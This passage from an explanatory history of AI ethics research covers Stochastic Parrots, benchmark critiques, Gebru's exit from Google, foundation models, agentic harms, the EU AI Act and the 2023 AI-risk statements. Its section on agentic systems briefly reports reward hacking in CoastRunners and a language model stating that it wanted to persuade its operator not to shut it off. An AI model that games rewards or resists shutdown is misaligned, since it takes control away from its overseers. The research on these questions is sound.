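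Other researchers looked inside models. Bender and Koller had imagined a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub but not on any program's inputs or outputs. They argued that it could not learn to run a program. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) tried something similar on a small scale, training a model to predict the next symbol in programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each program came after a few examples of the grid at the start and end, but never the steps in between. Jin and Rinard then trained a probe, a simple program for reading information from a model's internal activity. The probe recovered the missing steps more and more accurately as the model's training went on, and a further experiment checked that the model, not the probe, had worked them out.

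This does not quite refute the Java argument, because the model did see some starting and finishing grids. Bender and Koller had accepted that tests inside real code could give a learner similar help, but they thought a human developer would have to equip it to recognise and interpret those tests. Jin and Rinard built in no such ability. Their result suggests that text can contain enough evidence about a small world for a model to work out what happens in it. It is less clear whether this is also true of physical objects such as coconuts. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that it is, on the grounds that models of text, images and sound arrive at a common arrangement of concepts without being trained to match.

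Researchers have not settled whether a model that learns only from text can understand language. In Michael's 2022 survey, about half of NLP researchers agreed that it could in some non-trivial sense.

### Stochastic parrots

In March 2021, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) returned to the argument about meaning in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a FAccT paper that made a broader case against building ever larger models. Google had already pushed Gebru out over the paper. She and her colleagues pointed to a race to build larger models. BERT had 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and by early 2021 Google had a model with about 1.6 trillion.

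Bender and colleagues first objected to the energy and money that large language models required. Training one translation model and automatically searching for its best design had emitted an estimated 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. The search makes this an extreme case; a single training run of a basic version of BERT used about as much energy as a flight across America. Raising a translation score by just a tenth of a point cost an estimated $150,000 in computing. Bender and colleagues also asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, which the sea may cover by 2100, to bear the environmental harm of English models when nobody was building comparable ones for their own language, Dhivehi.

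A capable model uses just as much electricity as a useless one, so this argument doesn't require the models to be weak. Its conclusion depends more on how capable they are, because people who weigh harms against benefits should accept more harm from a model that does more useful work. They should still ask who is harmed and who benefits.

The training data raised another set of problems. GPT-2's makers gathered web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Filters could skew the data further. The makers of one large collection threw out every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, including "twink", so the filter probably removed pages by and for gay men along with the pornography. Bender and colleagues recommended that developers set aside money for documentation and collect only as much text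 as they could document. This advice, too, applies to strong models as well as weak ones, because even if a company teaches a model to avoid prejudiced remarks, outsiders cannot check what it learned from unless someone kept a record.

Bender and colleagues feared that the field was spending its time on beating tests of understanding with systems that understood nothing. About 26% of the papers they sampled from three leading NLP conferences since 2018 cited BERT. Their complaint depends on the models being weak, and they had some evidence of that. BERT did surprisingly well on one test of reasoning about arguments, but its score fell to chance when researchers added negated copies of the questions, which made the telltale words it had relied on useless as clues.

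Critics had made this distraction argument against Bostrom, and now they made it against fellow NLP researchers. It depends on a guess about where large models would lead. Work on them was a waste if they led nowhere, but a sensible choice, at least by the field's own goals, if they led to systems that translate, write code and answer questions well. In either case, researchers could have neglected other work. Over 90% of the world's languages, with more than a billion speakers, had little or no support from language technology.

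"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" takes its title from its argument about fluent text. Readers automatically imagine a person with beliefs and intentions behind the words they read. Bender and colleagues argue that a language model has neither, and only stitches together sequences it has seen, based on how likely they are, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". People may therefore trust text for which nobody is accountable. In one case, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software mistranslated his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew.

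Better models make fewer mistakes like that one, although the remaining mistakes may be harder to notice. Other dangers increase as models improve. Bender and colleagues cited researchers who had used GPT-3 to write in the voice of a conspiracy theorist, and warned that extremists could fill their message boards with such text to attract recruits. More convincing imitations would be more useful for this purpose. Another team had found that larger models were more likely than smaller ones to reveal personal information from their training data.

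Later critics attacked this mixture of arguments. In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, Gyges wrote that the work should have been at least two papers, one with many valid ethical concerns and one with a mistaken claim about meaning. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that people keep using the phrase even after others have refuted a particular version of the claim, because nobody agrees on what the claim is. The same post discusses "No, AI is not a stochastic parrot", a later essay by Margaret Mitchell, one of the original paper's four authors. Mitchell distinguished AI systems, which she did not count as parrots, from language models, and defended the phrase as a guard against treating machines as human. The post agrees that people treat machines as human too readily, but denies that the phrase was originally meant to warn against this.

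The criticism is a fair response to the slogan "stochastic parrots", but less fair to the paper it comes from, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". Most of the paper would hold up without the parrot comparison, including its advice on documentation and energy use, which doesn't depend on a theory of meaning.

### The museum of everything

Bender and colleagues distrusted the tests on which language models were doing well. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) explained why in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, which developed an argument they had presented at a workshop the year before. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a Sesame Street character, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. After several rooms, he reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

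A benchmark, or standard set of tasks for scoring systems, has the same problem when people treat it as a measure of general ability. Raji and colleagues discussed two famous benchmarks: ImageNet, which tests whether a program can sort photographs into categories, and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), which combines several English-language tasks. Researchers had come to treat high scores on them as steps towards flexible, general AI. Raji and colleagues asked whether such benchmarks measure what their users say they measure, a property known as construct validity, and did not address AGI itself.

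Critics argued that benchmark scores did not show that large language models had general abilities. Benchmark makers tend to choose tasks for which data already exist instead of starting from an account of what general ability is. The data also come from particular places and reflect particular people's decisions about what counts as a right answer. A score on GLUE, a language benchmark, therefore shows only how well a system does on that benchmark's tasks and data. Adding more questions of the same sort would make the score more precise but no more general.

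The choice of tasks in a benchmark can change which model scores higher. Suppose model A scores 90 on English tasks and 30 on Swahili tasks, while model B scores 80 and 60. On a benchmark with only English tasks, A wins by 90 to 80. If half the tasks are in Swahili, B wins by 70 to 60. A benchmark score is a weighted average, *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …, where each *s* is the score on one task and each *w* is that task's share of the total. Any task that the benchmark's makers leave out has a weight of zero. Unless one model is at least as good as the other at every task, the weights can decide which model looks more general, and no one can tell from the data which weights are correct.

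To measure an ability properly, testers would first have to define it. They would then need reasons to think that the tasks represent it, and evidence that high-scoring people or systems also do well outside the test. Raji and colleagues wanted benchmarks to be used again for the more modest purpose of comparing systems on a specific task. For a fuller picture, they recommended other methods, such as test suites for particular behaviours, deliberate attempts to make a system fail, and close study of its errors and whom they affect.

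Bender's position on multi-task benchmarks had shifted a little. In *Climbing towards NLU*, she and Koller had praised SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, as a good step, reasoning that a system that captures meaning should do well on many tasks.

A finite test could be good evidence of broad ability if a model's scores on many different tasks reliably predicted its scores on new ones. Driving tests rely on a similar inference. An examiner sees a learner for less than an hour and still learns something about how she will drive next year, because people who can handle one junction can usually handle another. But someone has to show that a model's scores predict its performance on new tasks, and high scores on GLUE did not show this.

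Hendrycks and colleagues answered part of the criticism in their 2025 paper defining AGI by naming ten abilities before choosing tests for them, though giving each ability equal weight was still a choice. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) cites the paper.

### Does the system work?

Benchmark scores can persuade buyers that a product works when it doesn't. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, a paper at FAccT, complained that scholars, journalists and policymakers paid too little attention to this. They debated how to make a system ethical and skipped the question of whether it did its job or benefited anyone at all. From a set of case studies the paper sorted failures into four types:

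- **Impossible tasks.** Nobody could build the system, either because the idea makes no sense, as with software that claims to spot criminals by their faces, or because the necessary data do not exist.
- **Engineering failures.** The developers design the system badly, make mistakes in building it or leave out safety features.
- **Failures after deployment.** The system meets conditions it can't handle, someone attacks it, or people use it in ways its developers did not expect.
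- **Communication failures.** The seller exaggerates or misdescribes what the system can do.

The pneumonia program that advised doctors to send asthma patients home was an engineering failure. If half a minute of video reveals nothing about how well someone will work, the video-interview software that Narayanan called snake oil was built for an impossible task. If its sellers knew this, it was also a communication failure.

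The type of failure matters because it points to a remedy. Consumer protection law already covers products that don't do what their sellers promised, so legislators don't need a new theory of AI ethics to deal with them. Customers can also complain about such products without first proving discrimination, which is often difficult.

The charge of taking for granted that AI works also applies to fairness researchers. They spent years debating which kind of equality COMPAS, a tool for predicting rearrest, should satisfy, although Narayanan had pointed out that a much simpler formula predicted rearrest about as well. People who worried about superintelligence assumed even more about how well AI would work.

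But a system that works can still do harm. Police could use a perfectly accurate face-recognition program to track every protester home. The paper allowed for this by calling functionality a necessary first step, but a reader who stopped there might conclude that accuracy would solve the problem.

The four types are also harder to apply to a chatbot than to a risk score, because nobody has specified in advance what the chatbot is supposed to do. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), an expert review of research on general-purpose AI, reprinted the classification. It found that representative tests of such systems are hard to design, so it is also hard to say definitively whether the systems work. Assuming that a chatbot works is therefore as risky as assuming that it doesn't.

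### How the claims have fared

| Claim | Kind of claim | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No pure language model can do simple sums | Prediction about performance | Wrong since 2020 |
| A system that learns only from text will give itself away when someone needs practical help | Prediction about performance | Wrong for the questions that Bender and Koller tried |
| Work on large models does little for general language technology | Prediction about performance | Overtaken |
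| Text alone cannot supply meaning | Conceptual | Disputed |
| A language model's output has no meaning behind it | Conceptual | Disputed |
| A high score may come from quirks of the test | Criticism of measurement | Widely accepted |
| No single benchmark measures general ability | Criticism of measurement | Widely accepted |
| People should check that a system works before debating its ethics | Criticism of measurement | Widely accepted, but hard to apply to general-purpose models |

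The arguments about energy, training data and accountability are not in the table because they were never about what the models could do.

A critic who made all of these claims in 2021 could give up the predictions and keep the rest. One who cared mainly about meaning had no need to reconsider when models learned to add. In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared, Bender (2023) told an audience at a children's hospital in Toronto that language models "only mimic language use, without understanding". She added that there were almost no appropriate uses for them, despite strong pressure from sellers. The second statement doesn't follow from the first. A hospital that wants software to summarise patients' notes needs to know how often the summaries are wrong, how serious the errors are and whether the staff would catch them. It can test for these things without settling whether the software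 understands the notes.

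## How did general-purpose models become a subject for ethics research?

Between 2020 and 2023, some ethics researchers began to treat the breadth of large language models as a source of harm in itself. They could do this without deciding whether the models understood anything or predicting AGI. If a hospital, a bank and a court all build on the same model, a fault in it can affect patients, borrowers and defendants whom the model's developer may not know about. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" belongs partly to this line of work, because much of its advice applied to strong models as well as weak ones. Google tried to stop the paper, which might otherwise have attracted little notice.

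### The dispute at Google

Gebru had already dismissed fears of superintelligence in 2016. After counting six other Black people among the 8,500 attendees at the conference now called NeurIPS, she wrote on Facebook that she was worried about groupthink and arrogance in the AI community, not about "machines taking over the world". *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), the fullest account of the dispute, quotes the post.

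She could study language models without changing that view. She had already proposed datasheets, which record what a data set contains. At Google, she and Margaret Mitchell, who led the Ethical AI team with her, had developed model cards, which record where a model works well and where it fails. Language models were an extreme case of a problem she knew well, because they learned from more text than anyone could check. BERT was trained on 3.3 billion words and GPT-3 on almost half a trillion.

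In September 2020, Gebru and Mitchell learned that 40 colleagues had met to discuss the future of language models without inviting anyone from their team. Gebru wrote to Bender that month, and they began the paper. It reviewed existing studies and reported no new experiments, and Mitchell expected people to find it boring. When Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, heard about it in October, he replied that he would learn from reading it.

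In late November Megan Kacholia, a Google executive, ordered Gebru to retract the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. Gebru's manager could read her a confidential list of objections but was not allowed to send it. According to her notes, the anonymous critics found the paper too bleak and claimed that Google had engineered its own language models to avoid the problems it described. On 1 December Gebru offered to remove her name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and how, and made future reviews more transparent. If Google refused, she said, she would leave once her team was stable. She also emailed a list for women at Google Brain, the company's main AI laboratory, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices" and urging colleagues to stop writing diversity documents that changed nothing. The next day Kacholia rejected Gebru's conditions and ended her employment,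 also citing the email to the women's list.

Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned. She had threatened to leave at a later date, but Google removed her first, which most people would call firing. The two sides also disagreed about the review. In an email published in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, Dean wrote that the team had shared the paper a day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks, and that the paper ignored newer research on saving energy and reducing bias. Gebru wrote that she had told the press and policy staff about the paper before starting it, had sent it to more than 30 researchers, and had waited two months for the staff's comments. Both could be right about the timing, since an early warning is not a formal submission. But authors can usually add missing citations, and FAccT's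 reviewers accepted the paper.

Simonite could not establish who decided to stop the paper, or why. Gebru and others thought Google was suppressing criticism of a profitable technology. Some employees suspected a rivalry with other teams working on responsible AI. The best support for the commercial explanation is an internal complaint by Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, that company lawyers had toned down a different paper on language models and removed references to Google's own technology. Gebru's long conflict with managers over sexism and racism probably mattered too, since Kacholia cited the email in which Gebru complained about them. The summary of Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), an interview with Gebru, states only that Google fired her for writing the paper.

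Google fired Mitchell on 19 February 2021. After Gebru left, Mitchell had used a script to search her work email for notes on alleged discrimination, according to Simonite's sources. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), Google accused her of taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Her lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity.

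Within days of Gebru's departure, more than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people signed a letter of protest, MIT Technology Review (2020) reported. FAccT dropped Google as a sponsor, and Luke Stark, who studies AI's social effects at the University of Western Ontario, turned down a $60,000 grant from the company. Raji concluded that "true accountability" had to come from outside. Gebru founded DAIR on this principle, with an initial $3.7 million, according to The Next Web's *Can Timnit Gebru’s new lab challenge big tech’s control over AI research?* (2021). DAIR named four foundations as funders, including Ford and MacArthur. Its researchers could criticise large models without a company's permission, but outside institutions rarely had as much data and computing power as Google and couldn't look inside its models.

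### One model, many products

In August 2021, about 150 researchers at Stanford University proposed the name "foundation models" for general-purpose models. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) summed up the models' significance in two words, emergence and homogenisation.

Emergence means that a system's behaviour arises from training instead of explicit design. In earlier machine learning, a program learned from examples how to do a task, so programmers no longer had to spell out the steps. With deep learning, programs also learned which features of a picture or sentence to use. GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion, could also do a new task when a user described it in ordinary words. Its makers had neither trained it specifically for this nor expected it.

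Homogenisation means that more and more systems share the same parts. Researchers first shared learning methods, then network designs, and finally the trained models themselves. By 2021 almost all the best language systems were adaptations of a few models such as BERT. Any improvement to BERT can improve all the systems adapted from it, but they can also share its faults. A developer typically adapts a model by training it a little more on examples of one task, which may leave most of what it learned before in place. If the original model associates Muslims with violence, a program built from it to sort job applications and another built to moderate comments may both inherit the association, though neither developer put it there. Emergence makes this harder to prevent, because nobody has a complete list of what the original model can do or where it fails.

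Sharing a model matters even if it makes no single product worse. Suppose ten employers each use a separate program that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, and the programs' mistakes are unrelated. The chance that all ten reject a given qualified applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the ten programs instead share one model and make identical mistakes, the chance is one in ten. Each employer's error rate is still 10%, so an auditor who checked each program separately, as researchers had checked COMPAS, would not see that all ten employers were rejecting the same qualified applicants.

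Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) compares how often every decision-maker fails the same person with how often this would happen if their errors were independent. Sharing training data reliably made such failures more common, but the results for sharing a foundation model were mixed and depended on how developers adapted it. The mechanism is therefore plausible, but a shared model doesn't always pass on its faults in full. In May 2026 Stanford HAI, which houses the foundation models project, announced what it called the first large-scale study of hiring algorithms in real use. The study found that the algorithms could produce "systemic rejection".

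A shared model can also make institutions more alike, which error rates don't measure. *Risks of AI Foundation Models in Education* (2021) warns that if many schools use the same model to comment on pupils' essays, they may spread one idea of good writing, drawn largely from English texts.

Critics objected to the name "foundation model" more than to this analysis. Jitendra Malik, a computer-vision researcher at Berkeley, called the models "castles in the air". In *Response on "Foundation Models"* (2021), he explained that they were quite useful, but that language models had no grounding in perception or physical action. Marcus and Davis (2021), in *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, argued that a foundation must be reliable to build on. They had given GPT-3 a story about someone who drinks cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it, and GPT-3 continued it with "You are now dead."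 They also quoted Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech, who called the name a brilliant "PR stunt" because it made the models sound inevitable. Bender, whom they quoted too, feared that the excitement would crowd out other research.

The Stanford group replied that a foundation is by definition unfinished and can be shaky, and that the name made existing criticisms more urgent. Bommasani and Percy Liang wrote in the 2021 post that the models' current direction was not inevitable. This is a good answer to Marcus and Davis, whose argument also relied on weaknesses that did not last. Marcus and Davis wrote that such models were "lousy at arithmetic" and had no natural way to use databases, but by 2023 ChatGPT could use other software through plug-ins. Riedl's complaint is harder to dismiss, because most people who hear the word "foundation" probably think of something solid, whatever the Stanford group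 intended.

The Stanford report had chapters on both fairness and AI safety, and treated models' unknown abilities as a problem for both. It said that the effects of a particular product on particular users are easier to reason about than those of a model with many unforeseen uses. Ethics researchers needed a way to organise harms without starting from a single product.

### Observed and anticipated risks

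In 2021, Laura Weidinger of DeepMind, Google's sister company, and her colleagues described 21 risks in a long report, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. In 2022 they published a shorter taxonomy at FAccT that sorted the risks into six areas.

| Area | Typical concern |
|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | A model repeats stereotypes or works worse in some languages |
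| Information hazards | It reveals private information |
| Misinformation harms | It gives someone false medical or legal advice |
| Malicious uses | Someone uses it for fraud or propaganda |
| Human-computer interaction harms | A user trusts a chatbot too much because it seems human |
| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Training uses a lot of energy, or automation makes jobs worse |

Weidinger and colleagues also separated risks already observed in language models from those they anticipated based on other language technologies. They classed stereotypes, hate speech and poorer performance for some social groups as observed, so they could discuss causes, evidence and remedies. Researchers studying an anticipated risk have to argue from similar cases and decide what to watch for.

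This method gave ethics researchers a respectable way to study harm that had not happened yet. Unlike the warnings about superintelligence that Dubhashi and Lappin had criticised, Weidinger's anticipated risks came with an account of how the harm would happen. For example, people can see how a program that writes fluent text would help a fraudster. But older technologies are a poor guide to harms that only a much more capable system could cause, so the method can miss them.

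*The AI risk repository* (2024), a review that collected and classified risks from many earlier lists, used the taxonomy as a starting point, partly because the taxonomy and its related papers were among the most cited.

### Systems that act

A language model that only answers questions does nothing until someone acts on the answer. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, a FAccT paper, considered what would happen as developers removed that person. They did not mean that machines were conscious or morally responsible. They treated agency as a matter of degree, and named four features that increase it, especially in combination:

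1. **Underspecification:** the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
2. **Directness of impact:** its actions affect the world without a person stepping in.
3. **Goal-directedness:** it behaves as if its makers had designed it to achieve some measurable objective.
4. **Long-term planning:** it makes decisions that depend on one another, or predicts far ahead.

A student who uses a search engine to review the literature on malaria has to choose the search terms, read the papers and write the summary. A more agentic system would need only the word "malaria" to do all of this. Chan and colleagues called a factory robot autonomous but not agentic, because it may work for days without an operator but follows set steps and affects only the product.

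Researchers expected some of the harm to be slow and widespread. For example, when a video site trains its recommendation system to keep people watching over months, the training may reward the system for shifting people's tastes toward ones that are easier to satisfy. Researchers also feared that institutions would hand over decisions to AI systems one by one, each too minor to cause alarm, until people could no longer understand how they were governed. They also worried that power might concentrate in the few companies that could afford to build the systems.

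Their last category, harms that nobody had identified yet, brought standard AI safety problems into a fairness conference. In the video game CoastRunners, a program meant to race a boat learned to score more points by circling forever. In another study, more training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for achieving goals, made a language model more likely to say that it wanted wealth or wanted to persuade its operator not to shut it off. Bostrom's paper-clip machine would resist being switched off for much the same reason. Chan and colleagues warned against overstating the evidence, because a model can say it wants something without pursuing it.

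Chan and colleagues answered two objections that were common among ethics researchers. The first was that calling a program an agent excuses the company behind it. They replied that courts already hold employers liable for negligent hiring when an employee does harm, so a company can remain responsible for a system it doesn't fully control. The second, which came from Raji's work on functionality, was that companies may be slow to deploy more agentic AI products if AI products often fail. They thought that hype and investment would usually lead companies to deploy them anyway. Courts' use of COMPAS despite its poor accuracy supports this view.

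Chan and colleagues expected further scaling to produce appreciably more agentic systems even without a technical breakthrough, and it did. They explicitly did not claim that systems much more agentic than those already in development were coming soon. They also warned fellow ethics researchers against understating what models could do as well as overstating it. In terms of the four questions about general AI, they accepted that broad abilities already deserved attention and left the date of human-level AI open.

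The 22 authors came from both communities. Umang Bhatt had published on explainable AI at FAT\*, and Shalaleh Rismani had helped classify the social harms of algorithms. John Burden worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Chan had funding from Open Philanthropy and the Effective Ventures Foundation, both closely tied to effective altruism. The paper is good evidence that FAccT would publish such work, but weaker evidence that established fairness researchers had come to share these concerns. Mitchell did take up the subject later, and in 2025 she and her colleagues argued that nobody should build fully autonomous agents.

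### The brief on the EU AI Act

Chan and colleagues criticised the European Union's draft AI Act for regulating systems according to their use. Some of the best-known critics of AGI talk made the same complaint. In April 2023, Gebru, Hanna and colleagues urged legislators in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* to regulate general-purpose models from the start of development. According to the AI Now Institute, its staff members Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West were among those who led the work.

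The European Commission's 2021 draft imposed its main duties on "high-risk" systems, and defined high risk by use. This suits a program like COMPAS, which has one obvious purpose, but the developer of a general-purpose model could escape most of the duties because the model has no set purpose. If a large company sold such a model to a small firm that turned it into a program for sorting job applications, only the small firm would have a high-risk product. The small firm would then be responsible for training data it had never seen and could not change.

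The brief argued that some harms "can only be addressed" in the original model. For instance, if a model has memorised people's phone numbers and medical documents, every product built on it may reveal them. The Council, which represents the member states, had proposed some duties for the original developers but exempted them if their instructions excluded all high-risk uses. The brief compared this exemption to privacy notices that nobody reads. It also warned against approving models based on a few narrow tests, much as Raji and Bender had warned against treating benchmarks as measures of general ability.

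Their definition of general-purpose AI covered any model versatile enough for several high-risk uses. This included chatbots, but also ordinary statistical models that a government might adapt to allocate welfare. Such a broad definition would keep the law from becoming outdated as the popular types of AI changed. It also shows that their argument depended little on AGI, since nobody expects a statistical model for allocating welfare to match human intelligence.

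The Mozilla Foundation counted 57 individual and institutional signatories. Whittaker and Narayanan signed, as did Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and several researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI. So did Cave, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Whittlestone, who had criticised the division between near-term and long-term concerns. The signatories agreed on who should carry legal duties, but they may have had very different reasons. The Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with existential risk, also wanted builders to bear most of the responsibility. Its *FLI AI Act Trilogues* (2023), published that July, added that the law should cover systems that could plan far ahead or create dangerous chemicals.

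The final Act puts special requirements on general-purpose models, as RAND's *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* explains. These can't be credited to the brief alone, because the Council had already proposed such duties and Parliament was reportedly considering them. Legislators also didn't follow the brief in everything. The Act presumes that a model belongs to a higher-risk class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to the Centre for Future Generations. That rule singles out the largest models, whereas the brief expressed just as much concern about small ones that decide who gets welfare.

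## What did ethics researchers say in public after ChatGPT?

The AI Act brief of April 2023 came out during a loud public argument about AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. For the rest of that year, researchers, executives and campaigners published many short statements, often in reply to each other. The best-known ethics researchers objected to different parts of the warnings about future AI. The FAccT conference's collective statement contained no objection to the warnings.

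### The pause letter

The first of these warnings was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They wrote that AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks" and asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, take over every job, and perhaps one day outsmart and replace humanity. They also wanted new regulators, independent audits, liability for harm caused by AI, and ways to tell real media from synthetic.

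More than 1,100 people signed the open letter at first, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total later passed 31,000. The early list included fake signatures for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and China's president Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The institute then began checking new names.

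The letter opens with the claim that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research". A footnote lists twelve works in support, including "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which is a strange choice. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors had argued that large language models were risky, which supports the claim about risk, but also that the models string words together without any reference to meaning, which is close to the opposite of "human-competitive intelligence".

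Margaret Mitchell, one of those co-authors, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter took "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and that it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT4" meant. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that citing people meant claiming only that they endorsed the sentence that cited them. That is a sensible rule, but it makes the footnote wrong, because Mitchell and her co-authors did not endorse the sentence.

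Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, also objected to the pause letter. Its footnote cited a paper in which she and a colleague had argued that existing AI could affect how people handle nuclear war, climate change and other existential threats. She told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to make those threats worse. Two months later she signed a statement calling extinction from AI a global priority. In March she had disagreed with the letter about how AI might endanger humanity, but she was not a sceptic of existential risk.

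### The reply from the "Stochastic Parrots" authors

On 31 March Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major replied in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them agreeing with "a number of" the letter's "recommendations", including watermarking (hidden patterns that let software recognise generated pictures or text) and provenance systems (records of where a file came from), which they said they had proposed in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals.

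They particularly disliked the phrase "powerful digital minds". In a passage that Axbom (2023) reproduces, they argued that such language makes people imagine a sentient being behind the text, trust ChatGPT too readily, and blame the program for its mistakes instead of the company that built it. This was the 2021 argument about fluent text, now directed at people who wanted to restrain AI as well as those who sold it. Bender went a little further on Twitter. According to Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, she agreed that the laboratories were in an out-of-control race, but wrote that nobody had developed a digital mind or was developing one.

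Their other main target was longtermism, which they called "a dangerous ideology" that ignores the harm AI is already doing (Coldewey, 2023, *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter*). They associated the Future of Life Institute with a future of enhanced "posthumans" who colonise space, a criticism that Gebru later developed in an academic paper with the philosopher Émile Torres. Longtermism may explain why the institute cares about AI, but criticising it is a weak objection to the letter, because people who aren't longtermists can also worry about losing their jobs to machines or losing control of them.

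The authors had a better case when they turned to remedies. They named three present harms:

- companies exploited workers and took data to build their products;
- synthetic media reproduced oppression and polluted public information;
- power was collecting in a few hands.

The ethics researchers wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs, label synthetic media, and take responsibility for their products' output. A pause on training would not have imposed any of these requirements on ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) confirmed that the pause would not affect systems already on the market. The letter's other demands, particularly liability and audits, would have affected those systems, so the two groups agreed more about which laws they wanted than about what they thought those laws would regulate.

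They also disagreed about how much choice people had. The pause letter called for institutions that could cope with the "dramatic economic and political disruptions" AI would cause. Gebru and her co-authors did not accept that the disruptions were inevitable. They wrote that the race to build larger models came from decisions "driven by the profit motive" and that people could decide differently, which is an argument for something more drastic than a six-month pause.

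### Who should make the rules

Three days later, Data & Society backed DAIR's list of harms but objected to the pause letter for a different reason. In *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023), the organization called the letter "a clever bit of rhetoric" that left the industry to judge the risks of its own products. It granted that some signatories were surely sincere. It wanted the government to enact the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, five principles published by the White House in October 2022, and give them real force.

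This was only partly fair. The pause letter did ask laboratories to write the safety rules with independent experts. But it also said that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions and called for new public authorities.

The reply from Gebru and her co-authors depended on current models being weak, but Data & Society's statement did not. Data & Society began by accepting that AI could "transform or upend" many parts of society. If so, that is an even better reason not to let the companies write their own rules.

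### The extinction statement

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google, began speaking publicly about the dangers of AI. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded on 15 May that people should recognise when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and attend to today's problems.

A much more prestigious warning, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, followed on 30 May. Its single sentence ranks "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 350 people had signed by the first day. The signatories included Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center acknowledges "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks" in a short preamble, and its *AI Extinction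 Statement Press Release* mentions misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks. So the organisers did not tell anyone to stop working on present harms, but they left those harms out of the widely quoted statement itself.

Bender replied on Twitter that when "AI bros" cry monster to distract people from their practices, "we should make like Scooby-Doo and remove their mask". In the Scooby-Doo cartoons, the monster usually turns out to be a man with something to hide. She thought the practices being hidden were data theft, wasted energy, bias and polluted information. In June Meredith Whittaker, by then president of the messaging service Signal, called the warnings a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that was hijacking attention from the problems regulation needed to solve. Raji also complained that month of a "sci-fi narrative" that distracted people from tractable problems.

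The distraction argument had changed since 2016, when Kate Crawford accused affluent men of worrying about the wrong thing. Her criticism implied that their worry was sincere, but Bender accused the companies of distracting people on purpose. Bender had better grounds for suspicion than Crawford would have had, because some of the people warning of extinction now ran the companies building the technology. The *Bulletin* asked why anyone would keep releasing something that frightened them so much.

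But bad faith is a poor explanation for the statement as a whole, because many signatories were academics who were not selling chatbots, including philosophers, physicists and infectious disease specialists. Even if an executive signed for selfish reasons, the warning could still be true.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, gave the most careful reply, on the same day. Seth Lazar is a philosopher who sat on FAccT's executive committee, Jeremy Howard co-founded the AI teaching group fast.ai, and Arvind Narayanan had given the 2019 talk on AI snake oil. They accepted that 2023 had brought "a leap forward in AI capabilities". They also accepted that this had perhaps made it more likely that a future system would wipe out humanity. They denied that the risk was a global priority, for several reasons:

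1. People who use AI recklessly or maliciously could cause any harm that a rogue machine could, and could do it much sooner.
2. The regulations that industry leaders had proposed would strengthen those leaders' own power.
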